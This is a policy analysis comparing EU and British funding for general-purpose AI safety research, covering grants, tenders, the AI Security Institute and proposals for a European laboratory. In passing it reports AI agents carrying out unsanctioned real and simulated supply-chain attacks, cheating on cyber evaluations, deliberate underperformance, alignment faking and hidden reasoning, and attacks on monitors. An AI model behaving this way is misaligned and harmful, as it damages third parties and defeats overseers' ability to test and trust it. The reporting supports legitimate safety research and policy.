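The 2025 Horizon Europe topic on assessing general-purpose AI clearly passes this test. Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* gives the topic's budget as EUR 7 million, for two projects of EUR 3 million to EUR 4 million each. Applications opened on 10 June 2025 and closed on 2 October.

Under the topic, applicants propose new ways to predict which abilities a model will develop, measure abilities that criminals could misuse, and explain how those abilities arise inside the model. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and cyberattacks. One expected outcome is support for the AI Office's evaluations.

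Researchers submitted 28 proposals. The evaluators judged 20 of them good enough to fund, but the 2025 budget covered only two. Seven proposals scored at least 14 out of 15. Funding all seven would have cost about EUR 26 million, based on the average request of about EUR 3.8 million. In the same call, the Commission set aside EUR 30 million for a topic on improving how general-purpose models learn.

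The grant terms are less well suited to enforcement. A project has to cover only one of the research areas and contribute to only some of the expected outcomes, so it could study economically valuable abilities and leave out dangerous ones. The topic also requires projects to make their example tests available to providers. This helps companies that want to check their own models, but it also lets them train on the tests. A project can restrict public access for a good reason, but it must still explain how providers will get the results.

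The AI Office might not get finished tools either. The topic's target for projects is level 5 on the EU's nine-level scale of technological readiness, which means a technology has worked in a realistic setting but isn't ready for routine use. The remaining work would need further funding.

Only organisations from the EU and eight other countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, could take part. An American evaluator such as METR could not have applied directly. The restriction protects European interests but excludes some of the few people who have tested the newest models.

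### The AI Office's own contractors

The AI Office has also hired contractors directly. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists its tender for technical help at EUR 9.08 million. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which is separate from Horizon Europe, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

The tender has six parts, or lots. Five cover different systemic risks:

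- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over AI;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes.

The remaining lot pays for software and cloud computing to run tests, especially tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, links the work to the AI Office's powers to monitor providers, evaluate models and demand changes. For each risk, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm could happen and where the thresholds for action should lie. They then develop new tests that are private to the Commission and fit existing public tests into the same framework. The AI Office can also order more complex work, such as an uplift study.

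The private tests avoid the main weakness of the Horizon topic, because developers can't train on them. The work on thresholds is among the most useful research the EU could fund. Other tasks, such as regular briefings on new models and incidents, are closer to supervision than to research.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, announced on 2 February 2026 that it had been selected to lead the consortium for the weapons lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). It is working with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks. Three subcontractors provide further expertise. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, for which it will try to provoke harmful behaviour in models.

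Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, won the work on sociotechnical risks. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028.

The sums are small for the task. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* puts the weapons and loss-of-control lots at EUR 1.8 million each and the cyberattack lot at EUR 2 million. Over three years, the weapons lot provides EUR 600,000 a year. Divided equally among the six organisations involved, that is EUR 100,000 each, roughly the cost of one specialist. If the earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's spending is right, the whole tender would pay for less than a week of that company's safety computing.

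When the contracts end, the Commission will keep the private tests, but the people who know how they work may leave for other projects in 2029. The AI Office will have to hire some of them or pay for the help again.

### Security, privacy and robustness

The largest recent budget for making AI harder to attack is in Horizon Europe's security programme. The 2026 topic *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems* offers EUR 21.2 million for about five projects. Applications opened on 3 March 2026 and closed on 15 September.

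The topic calls for models that withstand manipulated inputs and ways to detect training data that an attacker has altered. It also covers "private AI", which would let governments and companies use models on their own computers without exposing sensitive information.

Some of this could make general-purpose models safer. For example, a method for finding corrupted training data might reveal that somebody had trained a chat assistant to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase. But the topic applies to AI of all kinds, so a project could spend its whole grant protecting a system that inspects factory parts. The projects must comply with the AI Act, but the topic doesn't require them to give the AI Office anything. The topic belongs mainly under general reliability.

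### A frontier model with safety research attached

The largest single grant that mentions the safety of general-purpose models is still open. It is part of a EUR 297 million round that the Commission launched on 17 November 2026, which includes EUR 107 million for four AI topics. Ideal-ist's *EU Frontier AI Initiative* lists the grant at EUR 44 million for a single project, the largest of the topic budgets it gives.

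The winner must train a frontier model that can handle several kinds of data, reason, use software tools and solve problems by itself. It must also research ways to reduce the computing power such models need and to make them safer. The text does not specify how to divide the money between these tasks.

Its list of possible safety research topics is up to date. It includes models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, models that exploit mistakes in human supervision, and models that hide information in their written reasoning. It also covers jailbreaks, interpretability and the dangers of AI agents. But applicants may choose among these topics, and they can meet the safety requirement by building AI agents that evaluate other models.

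Combining the work in one project would let safety researchers study a frontier model while it is in training, which they rarely get to do. But the team has to produce a model with state-of-the-art performance, so it will be under pressure to move computing power from safety to training whenever the model falls behind. A fixed minimum for safety research would reduce that pressure. Funding a single team also goes against the lesson from energy research that money should be spread over several approaches.

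The EUR 44 million may not have to pay for all the computing. When a participant at an information day asked who would provide it, the Commission pointed to the AI Factories, a network of EU-backed supercomputing centres. Projects funded by Horizon Europe have a faster way to apply for computing time there.

Other EU funding supports AI capabilities without this emphasis on safety. DevelopmentAid's *Advancing Large AI Models* lists EUR 50 million for extending what large models can do and the kinds of data they can handle. In February 2026, the European Commission launched a competition to train a European frontier model (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). It selected the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, as the winner, and the consortium will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

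The EU is paying for an open model, whose most obvious safety problem is that retraining can remove its safeguards. The funding topics on assessment, robustness and frontier AI don't mention safeguards that survive retraining. Applicants could propose such work under the broad wording on robustness, but the EU hasn't asked anyone to do it.

### The part of RAISE that studies AI itself

RAISE, the Commission's initiative to pool resources for AI in research, has two aims. One is to use AI in other sciences, which is the purpose of the EUR 90 million call. The other, called "Science for AI", is to understand AI itself better, so safety research would fit there.

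The Commission is starting the second part with a pilot, which DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* describes as a virtual "European AI Institute" that would link leading AI research laboratories. Its reference number suggests that the pilot belongs to the larger of two sets of calls the Commission opened in January 2026. According to the official text on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the pilot should work with the existing Networks of Excellence and other basic AI research that the EU funds.

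A virtual institute can start quickly because it uses existing laboratories. But its members keep their own employers and priorities, so it would struggle to respond to an incident as quickly as a permanent safety institute. The frontier AI project must also consider RAISE's priorities when choosing its research topics, so whoever sets those priorities could influence how much safety work the EUR 44 million funds.

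Most of the January money has other purposes. The total of EUR 307.3 million consists of one call of EUR 221.8 million and another of EUR 85.5 million, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026). The calls cover areas including robotics, quantum technology, photonics (technology that uses light), virtual worlds, new materials and AI agents. More than EUR 40 million goes to open internet software.

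### Evaluating models for cyberattacks

In July 2026, the European Commission sent EU governments its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. The Brussels Times reports that the plan promises a dedicated funding call to create an EU capacity for evaluating advanced models, which should begin work in 2027 and support the AI Office by strengthening outside assessments.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, will also build a secure platform for testing AI, including in simulated environments. If its designers learn from the escapes that summer, the platform could help keep models from attacking real systems during tests, a risk that test scores don't show.

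Other parts of the plan support using AI for cyber defence. ENISA will help set the conditions for public bodies and companies to access advanced cyber tools, and a competition will reward new tools. A tool that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network could prevent a lot of harm, including harm from AI, but it does not show whether a provider has complied with the AI Act.

The evaluation capacity should outlast the AI Office's contracts if it has permanent staff. But the AI Office is already using its powers, and until the new capacity is ready, the Office will have to rely on its own staff and the EUR 2 million cyberattack lot.

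### How much goes to the safety of general-purpose models?

The share can be estimated from the main digital research calls of 2025 and 2026, the AI Office's tender and the security topic. The low, middle and high columns show how much of each budget, in millions of euros, might go to the safety of general-purpose models.

| Funding | Total | Main purpose | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
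| 2025 topic on assessing general-purpose AI | 7 | Safety of general-purpose models | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Six other topics in the same 2025 call | 125 | Capability, adoption and reliability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Office tender | 9.1 | Safety of general-purpose models | 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| January 2026 calls | 307.3 | Adoption and new technology | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 topic on security, privacy and robustness | 21.2 | General reliability | 0 | 5.3 | 21.2 |
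| Frontier AI project | 44 | Capability | 4.4 | 11 | 22 |
| Eleven other topics from November 2026 | 253 | Adoption and new technology | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 766.6 | | 15.9 | 32.4 | 59.3 |

The low estimate excludes half of the tender as supervision rather than research and assumes that the frontier AI project spends a tenth of its grant on safety. The middle estimate counts the whole tender, a quarter of the frontier budget and a quarter of the security budget. For the frontier project, that would mean spending half on training the model and splitting the rest equally between efficiency and safety. The high estimate counts half of the frontier grant and the entire security budget.

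On these assumptions, about 4% of the money (range 2% to 8%) goes to the safety of general-purpose models. But the total also covers subjects outside AI, such as photonics and virtual worlds. In the calls other than January's, whose budget is harder to divide by subject, AI topics receive about EUR 244 million of EUR 459 million, or roughly half. If AI's share of the January calls is the same, the safety of general-purpose models receives about 8% of the AI money (range 4% to 15%).

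The largest uncertainty is how future grant winners will divide their budgets. The January calls could also include some safety research, particularly in the RAISE pilot. Each additional EUR 10 million for safety research would raise its share of the total by about 1.3 percentage points. The table leaves out the new cyber evaluation capacity, which would raise the share, and the EUR 90 million for AI in science, which would lower it.

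The calls in the table make up most of the relevant budget. Ideal-ist puts the budget for digital topics at EUR 678.3 million in this part of the 2026–2027 work programme, which the Commission adopted on 11 December 2025. The January and November rounds together come to EUR 604.3 million. Horizon Europe's total spending over the two years will be EUR 14 billion, so even the high estimate is less than half a percent of that.

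The Commission has so far awarded about EUR 16 million, roughly half of the middle estimate, to the two assessment projects it selected and to the AI Office's contractors, who have started work. The other half depends on grants whose winners the Commission hasn't announced.

There is little sign that the EU will fund more safety research before 2028. A draft of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* lists ten topics under the heading "AI Continent", and only the frontier AI topic mentions safety in its title. Projects under the other topics may still include safety work, but applicants usually give most space to what the topic asks for.

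### What reaches the AI Office

The tender is the most directly tied to enforcement, because the AI Office helps design the work and receives the results. The planned cyber evaluation capacity is also explicitly meant to support the Office. The assessment grants list the Office as an intended user, but neither project has to produce a particular tool for it.

The Joint Research Centre has also published a collection of outside scientific reports on how to measure the computing power, capabilities and risks of general-purpose models (JRC, 2025). The reports are meant to inform how the EU applies the AI Act, including how it identifies the models that fall under the rules.

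Some other EU funding for testing supports enforcement, but not of the rules for general-purpose models. In 2024 the EU called for a pilot of Union Testing Facilities, which DevelopmentAid describes as helping national authorities check AI systems already on the market. For example, the pilot could help an authority test a system that screens job applicants. It was to produce testing procedures and training for officials, some of which the AI Office might be able to reuse.

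The frontier AI topic mentions neither the AI Office nor the AI Act, although it covers several problems the Office needs to understand. If the project found a reliable way to detect a model that hides its reasoning, the Office might have to learn about it from a scientific article. The Commission could easily fix this by using the grant agreement to require the winner to brief the Office and give it usable code. The winner will probably not sign that agreement until late 2027.

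### How long the money takes

AI companies release new models much faster than the EU awards new grants. Applications for the 2025 assessment topic opened about a year before the June 2026 deadline for signing the grants. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol that month, and OpenAI released the model's successor in September. If the time horizon METR measures kept doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year.

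The frontier AI topic will take longer. It first appeared in December 2025, and the Commission opened applications 11 months later, with a deadline of 18 March 2027. The Commission then has up to eight months to choose a winner and sign the grant. If it uses all that time, the process will have taken 23 months, during which the models' tasks would grow more than fiftyfold in length on the same trend. If the project then runs for four years, as a participant at the information day assumed, it will finish in late 2031.

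Slow funding is a serious problem for a test built around a particular generation of models, but it does less damage to research on lasting questions, such as how to estimate rare failures or how a network represents a goal. Horizon Europe would therefore do better to fund methods for producing new tests and to let projects change their plans as models improve.

Procurement has been somewhat faster and more flexible. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the AI Office's tender on 2 May 2025. The Commission accepted bids until 25 August, and Technopolis began work in January 2026, eight months after the announcement. The contractors must also report on new models and carry out evaluations on request, so each release doesn't require a new contract.

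The Commission can move faster still. Its competition to train a frontier model took about four months from launch to the choice of a winner, half as long as the tender and a third as long as the assessment grants might have taken. That competition had a single winner and a clearly defined product, which makes selection easier. A competition for a specific safety tool, such as a way to detect whether a model recognises a test, could be just as quick.

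### Who checks whether the money works

Independent observers monitored the evaluation of the 2025 digital call, including the topic on assessing general-purpose AI. According to Ideal-ist, they found the process fair, transparent and confidential, and so well run that their job was "almost obsolete". They suggested only that evaluators examine more closely how applicants would carry out their projects.

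The observers' praise is reassuring about how the Commission chose among 500 proposals. But they reviewed the selection before the projects began, so they couldn't judge whether the research was useful or whether the Commission had asked for the right things in its call. Their suggestion deserves attention, because even an excellent idea for a test is of little use to the AI Office if the team cannot turn it into software that runs on a commercial model.

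The call requires projects to set their own performance indicators, compare their methods with others and take part in international evaluation contests. These measures could show whether a new test works better than an old one. But they don't require anyone to record whether the AI Office has used the test, whether it revealed a danger that a provider had missed, or whether a provider changed a model as a result. The Commission could ask the AI Office for that information a year after each project ends and use it to decide which kinds of research to fund again.

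## What do national programmes show about funding research without binding rules?

The EU adopted binding rules for general-purpose AI but has spent little on research to support them. Since 2023, Britain has funded a large public institute that tests AI models, but no British law sets safety duties for the companies that develop the most capable ones. Britain is therefore the closest thing to a test of what research funding achieves without binding rules.

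In September 2026, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described Britain as lacking a comprehensive AI law. Other British laws, such as the Online Safety Act, still apply to AI products. An MP had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but the government did not support it. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

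### What Britain pays for

Most of the work takes place at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government. AISI reports a budget of £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It began in the science department and is now part of the Cabinet Office.

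At EUR 1.15 to the pound, AISI's annual budget of £66 million is about EUR 76 million. That is more than the EU's main digital calls of 2025 and 2026 are likely to provide for the safety of general-purpose models, even on the high estimate of EUR 59 million. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because AISI's budget covers salaries and routine testing, while the EU estimate excludes the AI Office's staff. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at only about $10 million a year.

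AISI also funds outside researchers. Its early schemes included a bounty for new tests and grants of up to £200,000 for research on making society more resilient to AI. Its largest scheme is the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

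The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and awarded 60 grants averaging about £450,000. The success rate was about 7%, similar to that of the EU's 2025 topic on assessing general-purpose AI. The grants cover a wide range of work. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero received a grant for its safe-by-design system.

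The partners include the Canadian and Australian governments, charitable funders, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. This works like a levy in that developers help to pay and AISI runs the selection, but developers are free to stop paying.

The field's small size creates conflicts of interest here too. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, as a member of the fund's advisory board. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so his role is not evidence of favouritism, but a public fund should explain how it handles such cases.

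The funding is also less predictable than that of a seven-year EU programme. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now states that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A university that had hired people in the hope of a second grant would need other funding.

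### A programme that changed course

ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious, high-risk research, runs a separate programme called Safeguarded AI. It develops mathematical methods for showing that an AI system will stay within set limits. The original plan included Technical Area 2, which was to support a general-purpose method for building AI systems with such safeguards. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists it as cancelled.

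In an interview published on 28 November 2025, ARIA (2025) describes how quickly this happened. While the agency was still selecting a team, a colleague suggested to the programme's director that they stop immediately. The director agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive when they called him. The agency attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI. It expanded another part of the programme, which builds mathematical tools, and chose cybersecurity as their main application.

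ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* sets out the revised plan, in which many AI agents would use these tools to produce software that is mathematically proven to meet its specification. This could make a hospital's software much harder to attack, but it would not show whether a chat assistant is safe to release. The programme therefore now does more to protect society from dangerous models than to make the models safer.

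Public agencies often find it hard to end a weak programme, so ARIA's ability to stop one quickly is a strength. But that freedom makes it harder to commit long-term to safe-by-design systems, which may take many years to work. A funder that wants both speed and long-term commitment could let an agency like ARIA change methods quickly while fixing the share of its budget that goes to general-purpose models.

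### What the money bought

By July 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and signed access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of DSIT (2026), then its parent department. It often tests models before their release.

Some of this access goes beyond the models. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published early lessons from attacking the monitors that developers use to watch their own AI systems internally. Outsiders rarely get to study these monitors. A developer may be more willing to show its weaknesses to a body that can't fine it, an advantage of the voluntary approach that a legal power to demand access might not reproduce.

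AISI has also published findings that would help any regulator design better tests. It found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In another study, agents scored differently when they could use more computing power, so a provider that sets a low limit could underestimate what its model can do. AISI has tested methods for detecting models that deliberately do badly.

Some of AISI's research needs no permission from developers. AISI compared leading open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tasks and found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This suggests that after a closed model first gains a dangerous hacking ability, a government has less than a year before a model that anyone can download has it too.

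The most widely used result is probably Inspect, AISI's software for running tests on AI models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. British taxpayers paid for Inspect, but a European university or the AI Office can use it for free. The EU can't get AISI's private tests or the judgement of its staff this way.

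### From an accident to a finding

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what a criminal could do with them. The agents then acted against real people and organisations without permission. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

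Two months later the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of the same kind of behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this time in a simulation. AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Because the test was simulated, it doesn't show how often Astra would do this in real use.

The example shows the value of permanent staff. Within two months of an accident with one company's model, AISI had results on the same problem for another company's model. An application for an EU research grant would still have been under evaluation. But the accident also shows that an institute can cause the harm it studies. AISI described its security changes on 1 October and acknowledged that work remained. Any country that copies the institute needs to fund secure test environments from the start.

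Outsiders can't tell from AISI's published finding whether OpenAI changed anything because of it. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 25 days before AISI published, but may have seen the results earlier.

General claims about AISI's testing are more positive. As AI minister, Narayan told Parliament that AISI's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities in models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number in the dozens. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan says the aim is to find vulnerabilities with developers and fix them before many people use the models. But a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many were serious, or whether the developers would have found them anyway. AISI could settle much of this by publishing, after a delay for security, what each developer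 changed and whether the attack still worked when AISI repeated it.

Developers have no legal duty in Britain to act on the findings of safety research that British taxpayers fund. In the EU, the same findings could oblige a company that has signed the Code of Practice, as OpenAI has, to update its risk assessment.

### When access stopped

The weakness of voluntary access became clear in September 2026. Anthropic did not share its new Mythos 5.1 model with AISI and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

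Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1 (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Narayan warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

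If a developer allows four weeks for testing before a release, a seventeen-day gap takes up more than half of that time. An institute with a much larger budget would have had the same problem, because it can't test a model without access to it.

A British law might not have solved the problem either. The request came from the American government, and no British or European authority can overrule that government inside the United States. But a law can make testing a condition of selling the model. Anthropic would then have had to choose between keeping its model from the testers and selling it in that market. The threat is stronger from the EU because its market is much larger than Britain's, but it gives a regulator little power over a model that a company uses only internally in America.

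AISI also has no power to make a company report an incident, delay a release or accept AISI's assessment over its own. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee therefore wants a law in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. The regulator would be separate from AISI, which would provide the technical evidence.

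### Has the institute delayed a law?

Britain's experience also bears on the fear that governments will fund research instead of regulating. Successive governments have promised AI legislation, but three years after AISI was founded, Britain still has no such law. In October 2026 Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to consider requiring reports of serious AI incidents through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She added that even the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

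The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave stronger warnings on 30 November, but he still relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. He wants the G20 countries to agree on four principles, including checks by independent experts. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes him asking developers to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

This is consistent with research funding reducing the pressure to regulate, but doesn't prove that it did. Ministers may also have held back because they wanted investment or feared a dispute with Washington. AISI has also strengthened the case for rules, since Burnham based part of his warning on its advice and asked it to publish a letter about the growing risks. Without the institute, Britain might still have had no law, and its prime minister might not have called for international limits.

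### France, Germany and the rest of the EU

France founded its own institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, in 2025. It coordinates existing public bodies, including the computer science institute Inria, which had formed a research partnership with AISI a year earlier. This avoids building an organisation from scratch, but the member bodies also have other work to do.

Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety in June 2026. Germany also has SPRIND, a federal agency for breakthrough innovation, which CFG names alongside ARIA as a model for new European agencies. But SPRIND supports many kinds of technology, and neither its existence nor Germany's general spending on AI research shows how much the country spends on the safety of general-purpose models.

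No EU country can show what funding does without binding rules, because the AI Act applies in all of them. National programmes could show whether extra research makes the Act easier to enforce. For example, a French or German team might develop a test that the AI Office uses in an investigation. Judging these programmes would require governments to publish how much they spend on research into general-purpose models and how the AI Office uses the results.

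### Britain and the EU compared

| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year for AISI, plus grants that it partly funds with others | About EUR 32 million from the main 2025 and 2026 calls (middle estimate), excluding AI Office staff |
| In-house expertise | More than 100 technical staff at AISI | AI Office staff, with contractors for about three years |
| Access to models | Often before release, if the developer agrees | The AI Office can demand access for an evaluation |
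| Legal power over developers | None for AISI | The Commission can require changes, restrict a model and impose fines |
| Results so far | More than 30 models tested by July 2026 | First formal requests in August 2026, with no public fine or order by early December |

Britain can find a danger but can't order anyone to remove it. The EU can give that order, but only after an evaluation, and it has fewer people than Britain to carry one out.

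However, two cases can't prove that funding and rules are complements. That would require four results: what happens with both policies (B), with rules alone (R), with funding alone (F) and with neither (N). The policies are complements if

B − R > F − N

The condition held in the earlier worked example, but the numbers there were invented. Britain gives a rough idea of F. The EU lies somewhere between R and B because it funds some research and its strongest powers are only a few months old. Nobody has observed N for a comparable country, and the results have no common unit of measurement.

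Britain and the EU also differ in ways unrelated to either policy. Britain has close intelligence ties with the United States and is home to Google DeepMind. Both may have helped AISI gain access and recruit staff. The two cases are also not independent, because the same companies sell the same models in both places. A developer may cooperate with AISI partly because the EU's Code requires outside evaluation. A better comparison would track one dangerous finding through both systems and record what the developer changed after AISI reported it, and what it changed only once the AI Office could order it to.

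## What has been proposed for Europe next?

The EU can order a developer to change a dangerous model, but it has little research of its own to base that order on. Proposals to fill this gap range from spending more through existing funds to building a laboratory costing tens of billions of euros. The most expensive proposals are mainly meant to help Europe catch up with the United States, so spending more would not always produce more safety research.

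### A European alternative to ChatGPT

The largest proposal came in November 2023, when two associations, CLAIRE for AI researchers and euRobotics for the robotics sector, called for about EUR 100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029. Their *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the yearly cost at EUR 16.7 billion, 12 times the budget of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and 73% of NASA's. The associations wanted Europeans to have trustworthy alternatives to foreign generative AI by 2030.

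The associations proposed a "CERN for AI", a central hub with computing power, data and testing facilities, connected to research centres across Europe. Researchers would work at the hub for a fixed time and then take their new skills and contacts home. EU and associated countries, including the UK, would pay for it. The associations also hoped to include Canada, Japan and possibly the United States.

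The plan uses the EU's seven general criteria for trustworthy AI, but it reserves no money for safety research and doesn't mention the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. In the press release, euRobotics says that Europe must "not only join but lead the AI race". A European chat assistant could make Europe less dependent on American companies, but it wouldn't help the AI Office test the American models that many Europeans would still use.

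CLAIRE has more than 460 members and claims the support of nine European countries. But supporting an association is much easier for a government than paying its share of EUR 100 billion. Nearly half of the six years have passed, and the closest thing the Commission has started is RAISE, its far smaller initiative for AI in research.

### CERN for AI

*Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in early 2025, contains the most detailed design for a large laboratory. The laboratory would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and apply it to problems such as climate change and cybersecurity. CFG estimates that it would cost EUR 30–35 billion over the first three years, including about EUR 25 billion for data centres.

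Part of the laboratory would work like ARPA (now DARPA), the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. It would hire programme directors with ambitious ideas and give each three months to prepare a plan and defend it before independent experts. Those who succeeded would have five to seven years to carry out their plans, with wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. CFG would accept a success rate of only 10%, because it expects a few breakthroughs to justify the failures. Permanent in-house teams would do work that is too sensitive to share or that needs one group to stay together, such as training a large model.

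Political representatives of the member countries would control the board. CFG reasons that governments will try to influence such a laboratory anyway, and that it is better for them to do so openly. The representatives would set overall strategy but leave daily decisions to the laboratory's leadership, with advice from two boards of independent experts. The UK, Switzerland and Canada could join as founding members.

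CFG wants at least 25% of spending on staff and computing power to go to foundational research, including interpretability and systems with mathematical guarantees. It expects money to shift towards quick results without a fixed minimum. A quarter of the whole budget would be at least EUR 7.5 billion, more than 200 times the middle estimate of what the EU's main 2025 and 2026 calls provide for the safety of general-purpose models. But some of this would also be capability research. For example, the foundational programmes include work on more reliable reasoning, and a model that reasons more reliably can usually do more.

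The AI Act would affect the laboratory mainly as a developer. CFG wants the laboratory to adopt the kind of safety and security framework that the Code of Practice requires. If it put a sufficiently powerful model on the market, it would have the same legal duties as OpenAI.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for a CERN for AI, but CFG has become less optimistic about what one could achieve. In its 2026 report on AI preparedness, CFG concedes that Europe is unlikely to build systems that compete with those of the best-funded American and Chinese developers, and that some of the assumptions in its blueprint have "since evolved". It still supports the laboratory, partly because it believes Europe has an even greater need to understand the most advanced models if it can't build them.

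### Three directions for RAISE

RAISE grew out of a recommendation by the European Commission's scientific advisers. According to Times Higher Education, they proposed a European institute for AI in science because even public laboratories depended on a few companies for computing power. The AI Continent Action Plan of 2025 described RAISE as a European AI Research Council. The Commission's later strategy for AI in science calls RAISE a "virtual institute" and lists robust and safe AI among the institute's aims.

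The Centre for Future Generations' *the RAISE trilemma* criticises the Commission for trying to do too many things at once. CFG sees three options:

- RAISE could give academic researchers more money and computing power. This fits its current design best, but CFG warns that foreign companies might get most of the economic benefit because Europe has so few AI companies of its own.
- It could become an agency like ARPA that turns research into products. CFG considers a network with a secretariat too slow for this.
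- It could become a frontier laboratory with its own researchers. That would take much more money, and RAISE would need it well before the EU's next long-term budget.

CFG's objection to the academic option is weaker for safety research than for research meant to create European products, so the option could work well for safety even if it disappoints as industrial policy. If an American developer adopts a safeguard invented at a Greek university, Europeans who use the developer's models are safer, even if no European company earns anything from it.

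A few months before it set out these three options, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had recommended combining two of them. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* proposes a central laboratory together with agency-style programmes across Europe. RAISE would be independent of the Commission, spend heavily on trustworthiness research at first, and shift towards applications as that research succeeded. The two positions are compatible only if RAISE gets enough money to do both jobs properly.

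RAISE has reached the pilot stage, but its final form depends on national governments. CFG expects key decisions to need the support of at least 14 member states, which would make it difficult to change direction quickly.

### Safety science without a new laboratory

In its 2026 report, CFG also recommends the simpler policy of spending much more on basic safety science through existing channels. These include the European Research Council, which funds projthat scientists design themselves, and the European Innovation Council, which helps turn research into usable technology. CFG also suggests contributing to the Alignment Project, the British-led international fund.

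Seven CFG staff members rated this policy alongside the others in the report:

| Policy | Urgency | Political feasibility | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund foundational safety science | Very urgent | High | Low |
| Fund research to harden models against misuse | Very urgent | Medium | High |
| Hire more AI experts into government | Very urgent | Medium | High |
| Create agile research agencies | Urgent | Medium | Moderate |
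| Create a CERN for AI | Urgent | Medium | High |

CFG rated its own flagship proposal as less urgent and more difficult than funding safety science, which makes its ratings more credible. But its low difficulty rating for safety science funding is hard to reconcile with how difficult it is to hire experts. Approving the money may be much easier than finding people who can use it well, because, as CFG notes, institutions doing this research must compete with private companies for staff.

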